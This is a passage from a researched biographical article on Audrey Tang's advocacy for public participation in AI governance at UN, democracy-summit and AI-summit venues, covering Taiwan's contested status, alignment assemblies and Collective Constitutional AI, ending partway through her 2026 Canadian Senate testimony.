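# Audrey Tang on AI at international forums: democracy summits, UN meetings, AI summits and the TIME100 AI list

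## Speaking for Taiwan at UN and democracy meetings, 2017–2024

Audrey Tang (born 1981) is a Taiwanese programmer and politician who became the island's first minister of digital affairs. Since October 2024 Tang has been its ambassador-at-large for cyber affairs, a post not tied to any one country. In 2023 *TIME* put Tang on its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. At democracy summits, United Nations meetings and AI summits, Tang has argued that ordinary people should help decide how artificial intelligence behaves. Most of the governments at those meetings do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so the capacity in which Tang could speak had to be settled first, and it varied from meeting to meeting.

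Tang left junior high school at about fourteen, worked in software companies as a teenager, and became well known among the volunteers who maintain the programming language Perl. (Tang accepts any pronoun; most press reports use "she".) She later joined g0v, a Taiwanese community of programmers who build free tools for public use. In 2014 students of the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's parliament, and Tang helped them broadcast from inside. According to *Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador*, a programme page for the BBC's The Interview, she laid the internet cables herself. The government then asked her to help with media-literacy teaching in schools, and in October 2016 she entered the cabinet as minister without portfolio for digital affairs, aged 35. She headed the new Ministry of Digital Affairs from August 2022 until May 2024, when President Lai Ching-te took office. As a minister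 she published transcripts of her meetings, so readers can compare what she said at one UN session with what the UN printed.

### Taiwan and Resolution 2758

Taiwan's government, formally the Republic of China, held China's seat at the UN until 1971. In October of that year the General Assembly passed Resolution 2758, recognizing the People's Republic as the only lawful holder of that seat and expelling "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then the Republic of China's president. The word "Taiwan" does not appear in the resolution.

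Resolution 2758 does not mention Taiwan, and Beijing and Taipei disagree about what follows from that. Taipei holds that the General Assembly decided only who speaks for China. Beijing holds that Taiwan is part of China, so a decision about China's seat covers Taiwan too. The resolution does not say that Taiwan is part of China. For that claim, China's foreign ministry, as quoted in Global Times' *Lai authorities’ distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026), cites the wartime Cairo and Potsdam declarations on the return of Taiwan from Japan. UN officials have moved towards China's reading. Drun and Glaser (2022), writing for the German Marshall Fund, found that the UN's legal office had once cited only an undefined "One China" policy but now repeated Beijing's position.

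The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025) describes the main practical effects. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, with China's consent, and has not been invited since. In bodies where it is a full member, such as the World Trade Organization, it goes by other names, usually "Chinese Taipei". A dozen states still recognise it. Ten others switched recognition to Beijing between December 2016 and January 2024, roughly the period when Tang was in the cabinet.

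Neither side had changed its position by late 2026. Taipei opened its yearly campaign for UN inclusion on 1 September, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan launches annual campaign for U.N. inclusion* (2026). Later that month, the UN ambassadors of five allied states wrote to Secretary-General António Guterres on Taiwan's behalf, according to Focus Taiwan's *Allies call for Taiwan's inclusion in joint letter to United Nations* (2026). Nine had signed the equivalent letter a year earlier, which also objected to the use of Resolution 2758 to keep Taiwanese people and journalists out of UN events, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. 赵 and 张 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *民进党当局歪曲攻击联大2758号决议 国台办回应*, that China's Taiwan Affairs Office answered on 30 September that the resolution had completely settled the representation of all China, including Taiwan. On 21 October, China and Russia put the same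 reading into a joint communiqué, which Taipei rejected two days later, according to 彭 (2026), writing for a Taiwanese news site in *安保協會揭中國「文件戰」！2758決議沒提台灣 北京卻一步步綁上「一中原則」*. Since 2024, parliaments in Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands, and the European Parliament, have passed motions against the Chinese interpretation, though these do not bind the UN.

### Geneva, December 2017

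The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, is open to companies, engineers and civil society as well as governments. This gave Taiwan a way to take part that the UN's health and aviation agencies did not. On 21 December 2017 Paraguay, one of the states that recognise Taiwan, ran a session in Geneva on internet access in landlocked, least developed and small island countries. About 40 to 50 people attended. The chair, the Paraguayan diplomat Miguel Candia Ibarra, told them that a discussion of the digital future needed technology, and introduced a telepresence robot, a screen and camera on a mobile stand. Tang spoke through it from elsewhere.

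Tang has given two reasons for using the robot. In a later conversation, she said she had to send a "robotic avatar" because of "certain passport issues". On another occasion, she explained that when a Chinese and a Taiwanese representative meet in a UN setting, one side has to leave the room because the seat belongs to only one of them. A robot does not occupy a seat, so under the rules the audience was watching a film, even though it had been recorded only a second or two earlier.

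Tang spoke about Taiwan's online tax filing, licence renewals and airport gates rather than AI, then listed ten countries where Taiwan was paying for computer systems, including Belize and Tuvalu. After several Taiwanese officials had also spoken, Ji Haojun, a counsellor at China's mission in Geneva, asked for the floor. The Taipei Times quoted him as objecting to people speaking "as officials of a so-called national government". He said that the IGF was a UN platform for UN-recognised nations and no place to advocate Taiwanese independence, and that he did not know how these people had managed to register. His description of the IGF was plainly wrong, since the session's other speakers included the Internet Society and DiploFoundation, which are not nations. His complaint about officials speaking as a government was harder to answer, because Candia Ibarra had introduced Tang as "Digital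 Minister of Taiwan" and had called Taiwan a country several times.

Candia Ibarra did not try to answer it. "We are just talking policies," he replied, not politics. An ambassador from the Solomon Islands went further, saying that information technology had no nationality, that nobody should restrict who could offer expertise to small islands, and that he saw nothing political in what Tang had said. Ji Haojun answered that the UN was "first of all a political organization". He said that people had nationalities even if the internet had no borders, and that China was also ready to help poor countries. Burkina Faso and El Salvador, both on Tang's list of partners, switched recognition to Beijing in 2018, and the Solomon Islands did the same in 2019.

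Nobody stopped Tang's speech. Tang said afterwards that China "couldn't shout me down" because the talk concerned the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which China had also endorsed. The choice of subject probably helped, but so did the chair. The Chinese diplomat spoke only after all the Taiwanese speakers had finished. 류 (2017), in *대만 유엔주최 포럼에 화상채팅 참가해 中 맹비난*, a post on a Korean-language news blog, reported that China's foreign ministry then told the IGF to abide by Resolution 2758, while the Taiwan Affairs Office mocked the Taiwanese for overestimating themselves.

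The text that Tang published uses "Taiwan" throughout, but the Internet Governance Forum's captioned transcript, *Islands Surrounded by Land and Sea* (2017), has "Chinese Taipei" every time. Even the Chinese protest appears as an objection to "Chinese Taipei independents". The captions are rough, and the forum warns readers not to treat them as authoritative, but random errors would not make the same substitution every time. The forum's official summary, *The Road to Full Connectivity for LDCs, LLDCs and SIDs* (2017), refers to the "Digital Minister from the Chinese Taipei" and the success of "their economy", and omits Tang from its list of speakers.

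### The first Summit for Democracy, December 2021

US President Joe Biden hosted the Summit for Democracy independently of the UN and could choose whom to invite. He invited Taiwan, which sent Tang and Hsiao Bi-khim, its de facto ambassador in Washington. China condemned the invitation. Asked about this a week before the summit, Tang advised governments that felt slighted to "double down on realizing democracy" so that they might share the stage next time, according to a Reuters story carried by Rappler.

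Tang spoke by live video on 10 December, on a panel about countering digital authoritarianism. One of her slides was a map by CIVICUS, a South African organisation that rates countries by civic freedom. Of the Asian places shown, only Taiwan was green, for "open". China, Laos, Vietnam and North Korea were red, for "closed". The map stayed on screen for about a minute. When the moderator came back to Tang a few minutes later, a still picture captioned "Minister Audrey Tang Taiwan" had replaced her video, and only her voice remained. A disclaimer later appeared on screen that speakers' opinions were not necessarily those of the US government.

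The reason the video was cut is disputed. Pamuk, Martina and Brunnstrom (2021), in the Reuters investigation *The curious case of a map and a disappearing Taiwan minister*, relied on unnamed sources who said that the White House had wanted it cut. They said the National Security Council feared that showing Taiwan and China in different colours on a map at an American event would look like a statement about sovereignty. The US "one-China" policy avoids taking a position on whether Taiwan is part of China. According to the sources, the council was also angry that the slide had not been in the rehearsals, and wondered whether Taipei had planned it. One source, who was directly involved in the summit, said that the video booth operator had acted on White House instructions.

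Everyone who spoke on the record denied this. The State Department blamed confusion over screen-sharing and called the cut "an honest mistake". A spokesman for the National Security Council said the White House had never ordered it. Taiwan's foreign ministry cited technical problems. Tang told the reporters by email that she did not believe the cut had "anything to do with the CIVICUS map in my slides".

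The denials deserve less weight than their number might suggest, because both governments had reasons to make them. Washington did not want to appear to have silenced a guest at a summit for democracy, and Taipei did not want to embarrass its main supporter. According to the same sources, Washington had complained to Taipei, and Taipei was angry about the cut. Tang's statement doesn't settle much either, since she was connected remotely and could not have seen who gave an instruction in the booth. But the accusation comes from anonymous sources, and screen-sharing does sometimes fail. The sources' account fits the sequence of events better, including the disclaimer, but no public document proves it.

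Specialists whom Pamuk and colleagues consulted thought the map broke no US rule. US guidelines require government maps to show Taiwan in the same colour as China when colour marks sovereignty, but this map came from a private organisation and its colours showed civil liberties. Bonnie Glaser, who co-wrote the German Marshall Fund paper on the resolution, suggested that officials had decided from the start to include Taiwan "only in ways consistent with U.S. policy".

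On 16 December, six days after the panel, South Korea cancelled an online talk that Tang was due to give that day at a conference there, citing "cross-strait considerations". Taipei protested that this was rude, according to *South Korea Cancels Audrey Tang Speech*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster PTS. For the second Summit for Democracy, in March 2023, Tang sent a recorded message, which opened a session of an American-sponsored forum. The message was mostly about resilience to cyberattacks and disasters, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' summary, *Minister Audrey Tang Invited to Speak at Global Summit for Democracy* (2023).

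### Kyoto, October 2023

The IGF met in Kyoto in 2023, and this time the United States invited Tang. Taiwan had signed the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, an American-led statement of principles, in April 2022, and the United States was holding a forum on the declaration on the first day of the meeting. The UN's registration system was an obstacle because officials have to pick the member state their department belongs to from a menu, and a Taiwanese ministry could only have picked China. Tang registered instead as chair of the National Institute of Cyber Security, a post she also held. She travelled to Japan, joined the forum online, and met foreign officials on the sidelines.

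In early 2024 the *Liberty Times*, a Taiwanese daily, attacked these arrangements. Its coverage filled a page on two successive days, according to a description attached to a copy of the Chinese statement from the ministry (數位發展部), *數位部長唐鳳受邀參與聯合國IGF會議 維護我國尊嚴並實質參與政府分組議程*. The newspaper said that friendly governments had wanted to help Taiwan achieve a diplomatic breakthrough, but that Tang had been unwilling to appear as a minister. The Taipei Times reported that critics called this "self-deprecation", especially because she was in the city and still joined by video.

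In its English reply, *Digital Minister Audrey Tang Invited to Participate in United Nations IGF Conference*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs conceded most of the facts but disputed what they meant. The ministry said that registering through the institute had let Tang take part "without compromising its dignity", meaning Taiwan's, and that joining online had avoided trouble from "certain unfriendly entities" who might have acted against a minister attending in person. The first point is strong, since the alternative was to register under another government's name. The second was a judgement about risk, and the critics had a stronger case there, because Taipei itself chose to be cautious and the ministry named no host who had asked it to.

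The newspaper also reported that Tang had travelled to a meeting in the United States in September 2023 on a diplomatic passport, and cited an unnamed source who said that American officials had stamped the visa on a blank sheet of paper instead of in the passport. The ministry did not say where the visa was stamped, but replied that Tang had lost her personal passport just before a trip to the United States that March, and that the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, had agreed to issue an ordinary visitor visa for both trips.

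### Seoul, March 2024

On 18 March 2024, South Korea showed a recorded message from Tang in a session on AI at the third Summit for Democracy, which it hosted. Neither the South Korean nor the Taiwanese government had announced it. The Taipei Times reported that the programme mentioned a possible video in fine print at the end, and that Tang's ministry left it out of the daily schedule it gave journalists. A South Korean announcer said Tang was appearing in a private capacity, as an expert. In the video that followed, Tang introduced herself as "Taiwan's digital minister" and said it was an honour to "once again fly the flag for Taiwan".

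This was the first of the appearances described here to focus mainly on AI. In *Summit for Democracy*, Tang told the delegates that a "democratic approach, not a technocratic one" suited AI best because the problem was ethical and political as well as technical. The reasoning is that engineers can say what a system does but have no special authority over what a society should permit it to do. Tang's example was information integrity, meaning how far people can trust what they read and see online. She said Taiwan had invited hundreds of thousands of citizens to "co-govern AI" through alignment assemblies, which are public consultations on how AI should behave. The measures under discussion included labels on AI-generated content, compulsory digital signatures for advertisers, and citizen oversight of fact-checking.

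She also cited Taiwan's presidential election of that January as evidence. Foreign-backed actors had tried to poison the debate, and she said the public had resisted, partly thanks to "prebunking", which means teaching people the tricks of manipulation before a false story spreads so that they recognise it. Taiwan did vote under pressure without the outcome Tang feared, but the election alone does not show how much prebunking contributed, and Tang gave no measurement of its effect.

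Beijing objected the same day. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that Taiwan was "an inalienable part of Chinese territory" and called on Seoul to stop giving the island's ruling party a platform for independence activities under the banner of democracy, according to Taiwan News. A spokesman for Taiwan's foreign ministry compared this to a tantrum. South Korea's foreign ministry was more guarded. It said that the summit targeted no country and that Seoul's position of "respecting One China" had not changed, Ji (2024) reported in the *Korea Herald* article *South Korea rebuts China's criticism of Summit for Democracy*. The ministry had shown the video at an experts' roundtable, taking into account the precedents of the first two summits.

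Seoul followed earlier precedents for Tang's participation but narrowed them. In 2021 Tang spoke live, and the Americans captioned her picture with her office and the name Taiwan. In 2024 the South Koreans kept the video but left out her office. This was still a step towards Taiwan for a government that had cancelled Tang's appearance outright in December 2021, and labelling her participation as private made it possible. The hosts in Washington and Seoul wanted Tang's knowledge but did not want to be seen recognising the government that employed her, so they looked for ways she could take part without implying recognition. Paraguay did not have this problem because it recognised Taiwan. In Geneva, Tang used a robot because of the UN's rules. In Kyoto, the Taiwanese side itself separated Tang's participation from her government role.

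Two days after the Seoul message, reporters questioned Tang outside a legislative session in Taipei. She too now said that she had taken part as a private individual, Taiwan News reported, and that she had been sharing Taiwan's experience with AI to help other countries stop disinformation. Legislators complained that the ministry's spending on foreign travel had risen sharply in a year. Tang defended her deputy's trip to a cybersecurity conference in Prague, where he had met Czech officials in person, and promised to review the budget. The ministry would pay for travel only when a conference required attendance in person. Otherwise, officials would send a recording or appear by video link, as Tang had always done when addressing the Summit for Democracy.

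## The 2023 TIME100 AI list and Tang's case for public control of AI

The ideas in Tang's Seoul message had reached a wide audience the year before through the American magazine *TIME*. On 7 September 2023, the magazine published its first list of the 100 most influential people in artificial intelligence, which included Tang. Sam Jacobs (2023), its editor in chief, wrote in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* that the magazine's journalists spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources, compiled hundreds of nominations and cut them to a hundred. They interviewed nearly everyone they chose. The people they consulted included industry leaders, according to a press release from TIME (2023).

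Jacobs described no scoring method and no check on whether anyone's work had succeeded. The editors were judging influence, so a place on the list is not evidence that a policy works. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that spring to speak about the dangers of AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are both on it. Jacobs also disclosed that the magazine's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, as had Salesforce, the software company Marc Benioff runs. The head of Salesforce's AI division is on the list too, but nothing connects these investments to Tang's selection.

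Yasmeen Serhan, who wrote Tang's profile for TIME, credited her with using AI to improve democracy while many politicians were trying to protect democracy from it. Serhan's main example was the alignment assemblies, which Tang had introduced that year with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a policy organisation in San Francisco. Participants gave their views on statements such as "AI development should be slowed down by governments". Serhan also cited Taiwan's 2015 consultation on regulating Uber, whose recommendations the government adopted as policy. That precedent is only partly useful for AI, because the government could write the rules for Uber, whereas foreign companies decide how most of the leading AI models behave.

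### Democratic alignment

The profile is short, but Tang's Ministry of Digital Affairs published the whole conversation behind it as *Interview with TIME*. Serhan opens by congratulating Tang on being included, so the magazine had already chosen her. Tang said that AI took up about half of her time. She had also worked on language technology before joining the cabinet, including six years with the Apple team that built the voice assistant Siri. She helped adapt Siri to local ways of speaking, and much of what she told Serhan extends that aim from language to social norms.

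Tang called her approach "democratic alignment" and said it had two parts. First, everyone in Taiwan should be able to use AI and tune it to their liking. Second, communities should have a way to object. An Indigenous nation, for example, might find that a mainstream model dismisses its knowledge, which Tang called "epistemic injustice". The community should then be able to hold an alignment assembly and reach a rough consensus on how AI ought to behave. Developers could retrain a model on the result, or the community could negotiate with an AI company for a version that fits.

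Tang wanted such a channel for reporting and correcting harm in place before economies came to rely on AI, because of what had happened with social media. She argued that the makers of a service often cannot see the harm it does. A network linking alumni of a few universities looked harmless, and problems such as polarisation appeared only after very many people had joined. By then users had no systematic way to report the damage and have it put right. Governments had also become dependent, and Tang described agencies that felt unable to regulate Facebook because their official web page was now a Facebook page. She said China had responded to the same problems with top-down censorship, while Taiwan taught schoolchildren to check facts for themselves.

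This is a good argument for a permanent complaints system but a weaker one for a single assembly. People consulted before a technology spreads can report only what they expect from it, and Tang had in mind harms that nobody expected. She partly addressed this problem by saying that developers should keep adding new feedback to their models.

Serhan then asked how public opinion in Taiwan could influence the international debate when the European Union, Britain and the United States were taking different approaches. Tang replied that governments differed over what AI would look like in 2030 but agreed about the next 12 months, when many countries would hold elections. She proposed that they set the long-term dispute aside and build the protections they all wanted by 2024. These included measures against scams and cloned voices, a shared format for warning each other about attacks, and a way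 of testing models. Taiwan had already amended its laws against deepfakes in fraud, pornography and election interference. She called this common effort a "race to safety".

The proposal is attractive to a government that other states leave out of treaties, because it can share a warning format or a testing method without a treaty. Its weakness is that the agreement it relies on is mostly about criminal uses of AI, such as voice-cloning fraud, which no government defends. Governments and companies disputed how fast more powerful systems should be built, and Tang's 12-month plan left that question open while companies continued to build them.

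### How an alignment assembly works

An assembly begins with Polis, open-source survey software. The organisers ask a question, such as how generative AI should behave, and participants write short statements in reply. They also vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. Polis then uses each participant's votes to place them on a two-dimensional map, and groups those who voted alike into clusters, each representing a body of opinion.

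Tang showed Serhan a second program, Talk to the City, which displays the clusters as a constellation and shows Mandarin and English statements together. A reader can click on a cluster and ask why its members believe something, or tell them they are wrong, and a language model replies on the group's behalf. A professional facilitator therefore doesn't have to stay online to answer questions, but the model may give a reason that no member of the group gave. Later in 2023, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, Tang said that participants could correct the program's interpretation of their statements.

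The survey results set the agenda for a day-long workshop, where people with different interests in the question meet face to face. (Serhan's profile places the chatbot before the survey, while Tang described it as a way to explore the survey's results.) The organisers keep a long transcript of the norms the participants agree on. Developers then use the transcript to train a model with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of steering a model with a written list of principles. During training, the model produces pairs of answers, and a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" determines which answer the training favours.

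Tang told Serhan that the resulting model behaves "exactly the way the workshop's participants agreed that it should behave". She said this made AI development democratic, because the people would decide instead of "just a few engineers in the top labs".

### Who took part, and what changed

Tang named CIP, OpenAI and Anthropic as partners. Her ministry had joined CIP's programme on 25 May 2023, and by the end of the year Tang counted four assemblies. The first, in late March, coincided with the second Summit for Democracy and used Polis to ask participants about GPTs, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. People on Twitter were bitterly divided over whether to speed AI up or slow it down, but Tang reported that the participants agreed more than they disagreed, especially about deepfakes and false information around elections.

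For the second, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) recruited a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans over two weeks in June. Participants compared pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public, and could add their own. According to citizens.is, a civic-technology site, they wrote 44 of the 136 statements in the final pool and all of the top five. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) found that people wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. CIP called OpenAI a "committed audience". OpenAI had agreed to attend a roundtable and to consider and respond to the findings, but had not committed to acting on them.

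Taiwan held its own version, with two all-day workshops. Tang said these produced a collective constitution for TAIDE, a Taiwanese government project to build an openly licensed language model. She gave no figures on how the constitution had changed the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's experiment, announced in October, is the best documented of the four. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how CIP and Anthropic asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered unsuitable, which left 275.

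To choose among these, the researchers used a score that rewards agreement across groups. Polis had found two opinion groups, A and B, so the score for a statement *s* was:

score(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

Each term is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees. If 99% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is about 0.5, so a large group cannot outvote a small one. The effective cut-off was 0.723, and a statement with 90% and 80% support would just have missed it. The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

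The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost identically in language and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and rated the standard model slightly better for harmlessness. Tang's summary of the experiment as equal capability and better fairness was therefore close to the published results. But Huang and colleagues, who thank Tang in their acknowledgements, had no direct measure of whether a model obeys its constitution, so Tang went beyond the evidence when she said "exactly" in her interview. Their participants also wrote statements and voted without discussing anything with one another, so the process lacked the day of deliberation that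 Tang considered essential.

A small part of the experiment reached a product. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which accompanied the models Anthropic released in March 2024, reports that the company added one principle from the public's list, which told the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic credited this principle with reducing stereotype bias. Most of the other principles had not changed since May 2023. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 that explains the reasons behind its principles, whereas earlier versions listed standalone rules.

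OpenAI ran a similar exercise two years after the first. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts, and researchers compared their rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The rankings matched the Model Spec about 80% of the time. Where they differed, staff drafted amendments and reviewed them internally. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the amendments matched what they had meant.

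The public has had some influence, and Tang was right that ordinary people can write usable rules for a model. Her larger claim, that the people themselves decide, is not true of Anthropic or OpenAI, which chose whom to ask and which answers to keep, and were free to ignore the result. The people the companies consulted in 2023 were all American, although people elsewhere use the same models. Tang's clearest example that year of a company changing its conduct was Facebook's response to a Taiwanese law. The law made online platforms liable for victims' losses if they ignored a warning about a fraudulent advert, and Tang said Facebook had cooperated so well that Taiwan had not needed to fine it. Scam adverts were also the subject of Taiwan's best-known assembly, which the government ran in 2024.

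### The race to safety

Tang spent much of 2023 taking this message abroad. In May she signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and called on governments everywhere to treat it as a priority. Other signatories included Hinton, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Her entry reads "Digitalminister.tw and Chair of National Institute of Cyber Security", with a website address where other officials list a country. In October she also registered for the UN meeting in Kyoto under the institute's name.

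On 15 June she spoke at the AI Summit London, a London Tech Week event unrelated to the intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park later that year. She also joined British officials at a roundtable. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang attends London Tech Week AI Summit and Roundtable Meeting* (2023), she repeated the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war there and recommended a "Taiwan Model" of open AI and public participation.

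Tang was more cautious about extinction in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with BBC Newsday*. When the interviewer asked how likely AI was to kill off humanity, she gave no estimate and said she worried mainly about the "erosion of trust". Scammers in Taiwan were already cloning voices to deceive people's families. If nobody could believe a call or an email, she said, people would trust only those in the same room, and countries would lose the ability to work together on the next pandemic or on climate change. This connects everyday fraud to global catastrophe through failed cooperation. Many people who worry about extinction fear instead that humans will lose control of the AI itself, which an alignment assembly on deepfakes does not address.

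In September Tang went to New York for the Concordia Annual Summit, a conference held alongside the UN General Assembly. She argued for a democratic approach to AI in her speech on the 19th, according to Taiwan Today's *MODA minister shares Taiwan's digital democracy at Concordia summit* (2023), and would do so again in Seoul. A reporter then asked how she could make progress when Taiwanese nationals could not enter UN premises. Tang replied that Taiwan worked "from the sidelines" with companies and civil society, and that the leading AI laboratories were not sovereign states, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with National Review*. Companies are convenient partners for Taiwan because they can sign agreements with a Taiwanese ministry without raising the question of diplomatic recognition. Tang said that Meta and Google were also interested, but when questioned she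 explained that she was basing this on conversations she had had that day.

Two days later, at the Global Emerging Technology Summit in Washington, she shared a programme with Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, and called on countries to move from a "performance race" to a "safety race". The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang Attends Global Emerging Technology Summit* (2023) also records a meeting with Nick Clegg, Meta's president for global affairs, at which they discussed cooperation on testing AI models and Tang urged Meta to keep its promises to Taiwan's news industry. Testing was central to her idea, because companies can hardly compete on safety if nobody can measure it. She planned to open an AI evaluation centre at the cyber security institute by the end of the year, and told National Review that developers seemed willing to let it examine their most advanced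 models.

Tang also came to describe the extinction statement as only a beginning. In a conversation about the Bletchley summit, she called the statement an umbrella that had brought people together but "does not chart anything to do specifically". She compared it to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which set targets for 2030 without specifying how countries should reach them. She said a summit of national leaders could fill that gap by agreeing on ways to detect and reduce risks. Taiwan was involved in the summit indirectly through CIP, which Tang said had a seat at the table and was pushing the agenda of alignment assemblies "on our behalf".

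After leaving the cabinet, Tang became a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). Her biography on CIP's website lists the *TIME* listing among her distinctions. In the accompanying profile, *TIME* had praised her for the assemblies she ran with CIP, so CIP's citation is not an additional independent judgement of that work.

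## AI summits and messages to foreign governments, 2025–2026

Taiwan had followed the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, through the Collective Intelligence Project. Tang attended the third in person, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, four months after she became ambassador-at-large. Over the next twenty months she presented her views on AI to a security conference in Munich, a Canadian parliamentary committee, Japanese television viewers and the organisers of a commercial AI conference. Her focus shifted from how the public could help train a model, her main subject in 2023, towards what people should be able to do with a system already running.

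### Paris and Munich, February 2025

In Paris, Tang helped to launch ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that develops free, open-source software for keeping online services safe. It had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, according to ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025). One of its first aims was to detect child sexual abuse material.

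Platforms rely on large technology companies to tell them whether an uploaded picture matches known abuse material. Tang has said that smaller operators pay very large licence fees for this and can appeal a wrong match only through the company's own procedures. She would rather see mid-sized platforms such as Bluesky, Discord and Roblox work as a federation. Each would detect AI-generated abuse material on its own servers and turn what it learned into text that identifies nobody, such as a description of how an adult grooms a child. It would share that text with the other platforms, much as companies already warn each other about cyberattacks. The platforms would then no longer depend on a single central tool like Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

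In a November 2025 interview published as a transcript by Oikonomakou and Tang, Tang described one of the tools, Osprey, which Discord built. In her example, the parents, teachers and children who use a school forum agree on a code of conduct, and their moderator gives it to Osprey. A language model compares each post with the code and cites the words that the post violates. If the model makes a mistake because the code is ambiguous, the community edits the code. The community doesn't have to send the posts to a distant data centre.

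This works well for rules on which communities reasonably differ. Child abuse material is a harder case, because the law defines it and a platform cannot vote on it. Free software makes detection cheaper, but matching known images also requires a catalogue of them, which the software does not supply and somebody has to compile and guard.

Tang has said that she launched ROOST "with Yann LeCun and Eric Schmidt", respectively a prominent AI researcher and a former head of Google. ROOST's president, Camille François, described a smaller role for Tang in a letter thanking dozens of people after the summit (François, in *Launching ROOST*). She listed Tang under the Project Liberty Institute, a non-profit that promotes a decentralised internet and was one of nine founding partners. François wrote that Tang was "on the ground to launch ROOST", spoke about online pluralism, and discussed the project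 with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Schmidt was a founding partner and sat on the launch panel, but François did not mention LeCun. She credited two colleagues, Eli Sugarman and Juliet Shen, with making the launch possible, and Columbia University with incubating the project. Tang therefore spoke at the launch on behalf of a backer, and "launched" is fair only in that sense. François did not mention Taiwan or Tang's office. As in Kyoto, an organisation other than her government gave Tang her public role at an official meeting.

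At the end of the summit, 61 countries signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Two weeks later, Tang argued that people had misread the refusal as a preference for progress over safety, and that "the opposite is true". She said Britain thought the text was too weak on national security and had since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. She noted that Mandarin has one word for both safety and security. U.S. Vice President J.D. Vance had warned in Paris that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence.

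Her reading fits Britain better than the United States. Vance opened that speech by saying he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Even for Britain the fit is imperfect, because "security" usually means stopping hostile people from misusing a system, while much of the concern about AI safety is about unintended harm.

Later that week Tang gave a ten-minute address to the Munich Cyber Security Conference about Taiwan's real-name registration for online advertisers and its work against fraud. Afterwards she told a Taiwanese reporter that freedom and security "are not a trade-off", because a society that agrees on its rules withstands threats better, according to Focus Taiwan's *Audrey Tang extols Taiwan after Munich Cyber Security Conference* (2025). Her own example complicates this, because real-name registration takes anonymity away from honest advertisers as well as fraudsters.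 Public agreement can make that loss acceptable but doesn't remove it, and those who disagreed bear it too.

### The argument before New Delhi

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had "democratising AI" among its themes. Before it, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, published a series of interviews challenging the terms the summit used. In one of them, *Democratization*, Tang (2026) objected that the summit used "democratising" to mean widening access to computing power, which she called necessary but insufficient. She argued that a country with its own powerful servers has only "distributed the terminals" of a central authority if the models and the rules for governing them still come from Silicon Valley or Beijing. She thought this might even be worse than having no servers, because local machines would let that authority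 collect data in real time.

Tang proposed putting AI "in the loop of humanity", reversing "human in the loop", the usual term for having a person check a machine's decisions. She described voting every few years as a very thin stream of data, and wanted AI to help people listen to one another and act together between elections. She also wanted countries to measure the damage AI does, as they measure carbon dioxide, and to keep a foreign model out of their schools and workplaces until it stopped causing harm. Under her proposal, co-operatives, advocacy groups and religious organisations would do much of the testing, because no ministry could watch millions of AI agents.

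Tang's example of a social pollutant, "polarization per minute", is harder to measure than carbon dioxide because there is no agreed instrument for it. Her sanction would also harm a country that had come to rely on the model it was banning. She made a similar point in 2023 about governments that depended on Facebook.

In the same interview Tang said that "in Taiwan, we do not talk about future extinction risk" and that people there talk about the fraud they are experiencing now. Tang herself, though, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2025, in a post about a forecast that AI could slip out of human control by 2030, she urged governments to keep funding safety research even as new tariffs strained their budgets.

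### Testimony to the Canadian Senate

On 27 April 2026 Tang testified by video from Taiwan to the Canadian Senate's human rights committee, which was studying how AI affects human rights, economic security and the right to work. Seoul had left out her office in 2024, but the Senate's official record included it with a disclaimer, listing her as "Taiwan Cyber Ambassador, as an individual".

Tang told the senators that AI does more than automate tasks. It also shifts attention, authority and bargaining power, and in a democracy people must be able to see and contest that shift. She said the right to work should now include three further rights:

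- **To learn.** Workers should receive training before AI displaces them.
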